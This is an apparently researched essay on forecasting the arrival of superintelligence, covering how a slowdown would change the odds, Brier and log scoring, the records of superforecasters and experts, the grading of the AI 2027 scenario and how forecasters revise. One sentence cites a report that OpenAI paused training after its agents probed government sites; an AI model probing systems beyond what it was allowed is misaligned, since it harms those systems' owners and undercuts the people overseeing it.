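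This calculation assumes that a slowdown is equally likely however fast AI is progressing, but alarming progress is one of the main reasons to slow down. Suppose the chance of a slowdown is 60% in the worlds where superintelligence would otherwise arrive within the year, and 15% in the others. The overall chance of a slowdown is still 30%, but it now happens mostly in the worlds where it would delay superintelligence, so the probability of arrival drops to about 16%.

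The events of 2026 make a slowdown a real possibility. In August OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). In September it paused training of its latest models (Associated Press, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*, September 2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei called for the industry to coordinate on the pace of progress, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed that the industry needs to pace the frontier. More than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier development (Sandle, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, 2026).

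A two-week pause at one company delays that company by two weeks at most, and may not delay the arrival of superintelligence at all if a rival is ahead. A pledge has even less effect until someone enforces it. In September President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, which makes an American ban less likely in the short run. Christiano told Patel that if companies built very powerful systems and held them back, there would be a good chance that someone would steal them or the methods behind them. A slowdown by a few companies might therefore affect who gets superintelligence first more than when it arrives.

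A long industry-wide pause would have a much larger effect. In Davidson's computation-based version, a year in which nobody trains a larger model contains no trials, so the chance of arrival that year is zero. That is too low, because companies could still improve their algorithms, but it shows how much a forecast can depend on assuming that effort keeps growing.

Forecasters make different assumptions. AI Impacts' 2023 survey gave dates assuming that science continues undisrupted, while Metaculus users predict what will actually happen, including any pauses. Metaculus users who expect a serious slowdown could give later dates than Christiano even if they agree with him about the technology.

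Lifland and colleagues published their forecast together with a call for an industry-wide pause. The forecast assumes that companies don't pause, so if they do and 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher, that outcome won't count against it. Anyone scoring the forecast would then have to estimate what the companies would have built at full speed.

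## How well such forecasts have done

Nobody can score a forecast of strongly superhuman AI before the event, and even afterwards, one event is weak evidence of how good the forecasters were. Suppose a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) arrives in 2027. Someone who gave that a 60% chance did better than someone who gave it 40%, but the second person may have reasoned just as well. Years in which nothing arrives are even weaker evidence. In December 2025 Kokotajlo gave AGI a 9% chance of arriving by the end of 2026. If it doesn't, he will have given the actual outcome a 91% chance, while a sceptic who said 1% will have given it 99%.

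People therefore score the same forecasters on shorter-term questions, such as next year's benchmark results. Those scores help in judging forecasts of when superintelligence will arrive only if skill at short-term questions carries over to long-term ones.

### Scoring a probability

A forecaster is calibrated if the events they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. A forecaster can be calibrated without being useful. If it rains on 30% of days in a town, someone who forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Scoring rules reward forecasters both for calibration and for telling wet days from dry ones.

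The Brier score is the average of (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. The log score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Zero is again perfect, and worse forecasts get more negative scores. Under both rules, forecasters do best on average by stating the probability they believe.

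Here is how two forecasters would score on one event:

| | Said 4% | Said 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Log score if it happens | ln 0.04 = −3.2 | ln 0.20 = −1.6 |
| Log score if it doesn't | ln 0.96 = −0.04 | ln 0.80 = −0.22 |
| Brier score if it happens | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| Brier score if it doesn't | 0.002 | 0.04 |

Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 4% chance and another gives it 20%. If the event happens, their log scores differ by ln 5, or about 1.6. By Bayes' rule, someone who had trusted the two equally should now trust the second five times as much as the first. If it doesn't happen, the first forecaster gains by a factor of only 0.96/0.80, or 1.2, so it takes about nine such non-events to offset one event. The log score also distinguishes between forecasts of 4% and 0.04%, which the Brier score hardly does. This makes the log score better suited to rare, dramatic outcomes, although one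 carelessly low probability can ruin a forecaster's whole record.

### Dates that came and went

In *How We're Predicting AI* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 95 dated predictions of human-level AI, going back to the 1950s. More than a third placed it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, regardless of when the prediction was made. The experts' predictions were much like those of non-experts and those whose dates had already passed.

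That record looks bad, but it could only reveal predictions that were too early. By 2012 a prediction of human-level AI by 1990 had failed, but nobody could yet show that a prediction of 2100 was far too late. The same applies to the bold claims in *2025 in AI predictions*, a list of graded forecasts. Elon Musk had said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. Aidan McLau gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Problem that year, and the programmer Victor Taelin offered to bet up to $100,000 that by the end of the year there would be an AI that proved theorems as well as he did. The list marks Musk's claim as mostly false and the other two as false. McLau's forecast has a log score of −0.92, although OpenAI announced a solution to a Millennium Problem only nine months after his deadline.

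### The 2022 tournament

Questions about particular outcomes at fixed dates can reveal errors in both directions. In 2022 the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict hundreds of outcomes and try to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of its 172 questions had answers, which Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares with the forecasts. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what AI actually achieved:

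| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic multiple choice) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

On the olympiad question, the experts gave the outcome 3.7 times as much probability as the superforecasters. The four questions aren't independent, since all of them depend on how fast language models improved. If they were, multiplying their ratios would give a factor of about 65, which would be overwhelming evidence that the experts understood AI better. But if one misjudgement explains all the superforecasters' errors, the four questions together provide little more evidence than one.

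Both groups made the opposite mistake on climate technology, overestimating progress. For 2024, superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year and experts expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. The experts were further off on both. Specialists seem to expect fast progress in their own field, and AI happened to be the field that progressed fast. Across all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

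Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute partly attributes this to the questions, many of which concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but even the median didn't clearly beat the simple rule.

The institute's later expert panel underestimated AI too. The panel forecast that AI would score 14% on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of difficult programming problems, but it scored 33%.

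### Forecasts for 2025

People who expect advanced AI soon have also underestimated AI progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores forecasts that 421 people made in a survey around the start of 2025. Half of them expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030.

| Outcome at the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
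| RE-Bench (research engineering) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's biggest problem | 2% | 0.6% |

The survey's respondents were nearly right on two benchmarks, too optimistic on one and too pessimistic on two. Their biggest underestimate was of revenue. The survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but many would still have guessed too low with the correct figure of about $6.4 billion. They expected revenue to double or triple in a year, which would have brought it to at most $19 billion, while it actually grew almost fivefold.

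### Whether the skill carries over

Respondents who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the early questions and their views on long-term risk. We therefore can't tell from scores on short-term questions whose date for superintelligence is more likely to be right.

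One reason is that people can agree about next year's benchmarks and disagree about what the benchmarks mean. Epoch AI gives the example of Lifland and Ege Erdil, whose dates differ in large part because they disagree about how far test scores reflect progress toward replacing human workers. Scoring their RE-Bench predictions wouldn't settle that. Short-run skill also isn't very stable. Ajeya Cotra came third of the 421, then within weeks made the January 2026 forecast of time horizons that she withdrew in March as much too conservative.

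Forecasts also become less accurate further into the future. In 2021 Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year scenario that helped make his reputation. *Evaluating "What 2026 Looks Like" So Far* (2025) judged seven of its nine predictions for 2022 totally correct, then five of ten for 2023 and seven of sixteen for 2024. That is impressive for a scenario written before ChatGPT existed. According to Astral Codex Ten, its errors went both ways. It predicted that AI would master the board game Diplomacy three years later than it did, and that the United States would restrict chip exports to China nearly two years later than it did, but it also predicted a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

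The tournament's forecasters also estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. According to Hadshar, who wrote up the forecasts with the institute, superforecasters gave this 1% and experts on AI 9%. If he does affirm it, the experts will have given the correct outcome nine times the probability that the superforecasters did. If he doesn't, the superforecasters will have given it only 1.09 times the probability that the experts did. Only five experts on AI answered the question, so even a dramatic result would mostly reflect the judgment of five people.

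### Grading *AI 2027*

The *AI 2027* scenario gives enough dated numbers for its authors to measure how fast events are following it. For each number they calculate a pace, where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast, and then adjust the rest of the timeline to match. The scenario was published in April 2025 and puts full coding automation around January 2027, 21 months later. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take 32 months, until December 2027, and at 75% it would take 28 months, until August 2027.

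In February 2026 Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that overall progress had run at roughly 65% of the pace in their scenario. Scores on SWE-bench Verified rose far more slowly than forecast. The best score in mid-2025 was 74.5%, while the scenario had it rising from 72% to 85%. OpenAI's revenue was slightly higher than forecast, at about $20 billion rather than $18 billion. The scenario also had one company three to nine months ahead of its American rivals, but the actual lead was zero to two months.

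Their single figure depends heavily on how they averaged the results. They averaged over categories such as compute and revenue. Averaging over the 15 predictions would have given 75%, and taking the median would have given 84%, but seven of the 15 concern computing power, which they thought deserved less weight. The lowest-scoring category was AI's uplift to software research, at 17% of the predicted pace. In a reply on Second Thoughts, one author explained that this was mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of how useful AI already was when they wrote the scenario, so a large part of the shortfall comes from an error about the starting point.

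It can be hard to say what someone predicted, as forecasts of time horizons show. METR's 80% time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical fast run of the authors' April 2025 model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the graph they had circulated, which contained a mistake. The forecast therefore looks accurate when judged by the model but too fast when judged by the graph.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues raised their estimate of the overall pace to between 70% and 90%, with a central figure of 75%. They also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmarks, on which progress had been especially slow, so the increase doesn't show that AI sped up by a sixth. Their biggest error by then was overestimating public concern about AI, as the 421 survey respondents had also done. The scenario also expected China to merge its AI projects into a national effort by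 mid-2026, which had not happened.

An outside check gave a similar result to the authors' own grading. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that the scenario's predictions for August 2025 had come true by the end of September, and described this as only a month's delay. A one-month delay over half a year means that events moved at roughly 80% of the predicted pace.

None of this tests the scenario's boldest claim, that superintelligence follows coding automation within a year. Stretching that year by the same factor assumes that whatever slowed the first part of the scenario will slow the last part equally. In February the authors also expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved the step from coding automation to superintelligence to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

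### Scoring the surprise of November 2026

Lifland and colleagues reported in November that even the most aggressive version of their August model had assigned a probability of less than 4% to AI speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7 or more by then. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a factor of 1.15 to 1.3. If the true factor is 1.7, the model's log score is −3.2 or worse, calculated as in the worked example.

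But 1.7 isn't an observed outcome in the way that an olympiad medal is. It is derived from METR's estimates of Anthropic's overall pace and of AI's share in it, and METR was very unsure of both. The score should therefore depend on how much likelier METR was to report such figures if AI's contribution really was that large. Call that ratio r. Compared with a rival who had said 20%, the model loses by a factor of

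(0.20 × r + 0.80) / (0.04 × r + 0.96)

| r | Factor in the rival's favour |
|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 4.2 |
| Unlimited (the outcome is certain) | 5 |

If METR was three times as likely to report these figures with a real acceleration as without one, they are mild evidence against the model. They would count against it by a factor of five only if the measurement were nearly certain.

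The threshold of 1.7 also came from the report itself, and nobody had asked in August whether the figure would exceed it. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who tracks ten unrelated quantities has a one-in-three chance of seeing at least one land in the top 4% of its forecast distribution, and people will discuss that one. This defence is limited, because the speed-up from AI is the most important quantity in the model.

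Greenblatt's forecast is even harder to score. If Anthropic's overall pace rose only by a factor of 1.3, which wouldn't have surprised METR, AI's contribution would be a factor of about 1.2 and he would have been right. He also gave a range without a stated probability, so his forecast can't get a log score. Both forecasts look too low, but METR's claims aren't strong enough to call either a definite miss.

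### What a run of revisions shows

Forecasters can also check their forecasts for consistency without waiting for the outcome. If they expect to be more confident next month, they should be more confident now. Today's probability has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is.

Suppose that in October 2026 a forecaster gives SAR by the end of 2027 a 20% chance, and knows that METR is about to report on Anthropic. The forecaster would go up to 50% if METR reported rapid acceleration and down to 10% if it reported none. These probabilities are consistent only if the forecaster thinks METR has a 25% chance of reporting rapid acceleration, because 0.25 × 50% + 0.75 × 10% = 20%. If the forecaster thinks that chance is 60%, their current forecast should already be 34%.

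The expected change in a calibrated forecaster's estimate is therefore zero, and the revisions should look unpredictable. A long run of revisions in one direction suggests that the forecaster keeps updating by less than the evidence justifies.

This holds for the probability of a fixed event by a fixed date, but not for medians. Someone who gives 60% to 2027 and 40% to 2040 has a median of 2027. If they then learn which is true, their median either stays at 2027 or moves to 2040. So a median can drift in one direction without any fault in the reasoning.

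The date forecast in AI Impacts' surveys of researchers has only moved earlier, from 2061 to 2042 in eight years, though each survey had different respondents. On Metaculus, the date for "weakly general" AI was 2028 in October 2022, according to Hadshar, and was still 2028 in July 2026, although AI had changed enormously in between. Kokotajlo moved his date later twice by the end of 2025, then earlier three times in 2026. Three flips of a fair coin all match a quarter of the time, so the three moves in 2026 are only weak evidence that he updated too slowly. The evidence is somewhat stronger because the November move was the largest.

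Mowshowitz, writing as TheZvi, thinks that people who changed their minds a great deal after METR's report were probably right to do so, but that this shows they had made a mistake before. Staff at the companies had been saying for months that progress was speeding up, and six weeks before METR's report, the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.5 times or more.

The best reply is that the earlier evidence should have been heavily discounted, because it came from companies with an interest in seeming to move fast and much of it was self-reported. In May METR had found that one of Anthropic's staff surveys provided little evidence about the risk. When heavy users at Anthropic reported a median twofold uplift early in the year, a commenter in wunan's forum thread didn't believe it, because METR's trial had found that programmers overestimated their own speed. Independent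 measurements gave no clear signal either. Todd found in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Claude Opus 4.6 was exactly on METR's trend or slightly below it at 80% success. Mowshowitz concedes that the evidence from public models alone was ambiguous.

The AI Futures group had not ignored the staff surveys. In August Kokotajlo estimated current coding uplift at 2, while Anthropic's staff put it at 4. Under the averaging rule, the dispute depends on how likely METR's finding looked beforehand. A forecaster who gave it 4% in August had grounds to raise that figure when the Opus 5.5 card appeared in September, but the group published nothing between August and November. Some of the apparent slowness in updating may therefore be a delay in publishing, though the November change still seems too large for that to be the whole explanation.

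### Making the next forecasts easier to score

Forecasters can make such disputes easier to settle by naming dated indicators before the results come in, so that each side can't later cite whichever number it prefers. In February Lifland and Kokotajlo listed what *AI 2027* implied for the end of 2026, including a 1.9-fold uplift to AI software research and an 80% coding horizon of about three working weeks. If algorithms supply 45% of progress, as in the earlier worked example, a 1.7-fold overall acceleration means AI makes software research about 2.6 times as fast, which is well ahead of schedule. But the coding horizon is behind schedule. Three working weeks is 120 hours, and Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was about four hours in the spring. Public models would need nearly five doublings by December, at more than twice the recent rate.

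An indicator helps only if the competing views predict different results for it. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, describes a slow path and a fast one. On the slow path, AI excels at problems with clear answers but struggles with messy ones. The fast path includes an "awkward intermediate period" in which AI is superhuman at mathematics and code but still poor at setting research agendas. The state of AI in late 2026 fits both descriptions, so its success in mathematics doesn't show which path it is on. Progress on messy tasks could show this. The essay predicted clear progress on nearly all its indicators by 2026 if AGI was close.

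METR (2025) tested in advance which results would change people's minds. With the Forecasting Research Institute, it asked eight experts on AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in pace before 2029. Specifically, effective compute would have to grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' 8%. METR then asked what they would think if particular things happened first:

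- If AI beat the best scores on RE-Bench, neither group would change its forecast much, because many already expected that by 2027.
- If AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians would become 20.5% and 18%, removing most of the disagreement.
- If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts would consider the tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters would remain much more sceptical.

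This was a small pilot, and on some questions the participants' answers differed by several orders of magnitude. It still gives a reason to watch month-long research projects more closely than new record scores. The tripling question will soon have an answer. The last two-year period that could count starts in January 2027, so if progress is only twice as fast in 2027, it has to be four times as fast in 2028 for the answer to be yes.

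Graders can also commit themselves in advance. *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) assesses a 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three of the essay's eight main predictions as on track, one as clearly wrong, and four as open or too early to judge. It also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for the grader to explain away contrary evidence later.

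Giving a range for each input shows which guess could make the forecast badly wrong. A comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading quotes a retrospective on Cotra's 2020 model, which found that she had been close on spending and the price of computation but had assumed that algorithms improve by 30% a year, when the retrospective put the rate at 200%. Over six years, 30% a year compounds to a factor of 5 and 200% to a factor of 729. She had said she was least sure of this input, and a wide enough range for it would have shown how much earlier the date might be. Forecasters also need to choose inputs before seeing what date they produce. Lifland and colleagues tried to do this in August, but disclosed that Lifland had looked at some results first.

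The forecasters also disclosed that until August they hadn't agreed on whether their dates allowed for a deliberate slowdown. Some had assumed there wouldn't be one. If companies do slow down, nobody can fairly score the forecasts made before August.

When forecasters publish the reason for each change, others can tell whether it came from new evidence or a corrected mistake. In August 2026 Lifland wrote that he was glad he had allowed for undiscovered errors in his April 2025 model, because his own date of 2030 now looked more accurate than the model's December 2028. He made a smaller adjustment of the same kind to the new model. In November he expected SAR, a harder milestone, in 2027. Because he had written down his reasoning, readers can see that allowing for undiscovered errors had by then become part of the reason his forecast was too late.
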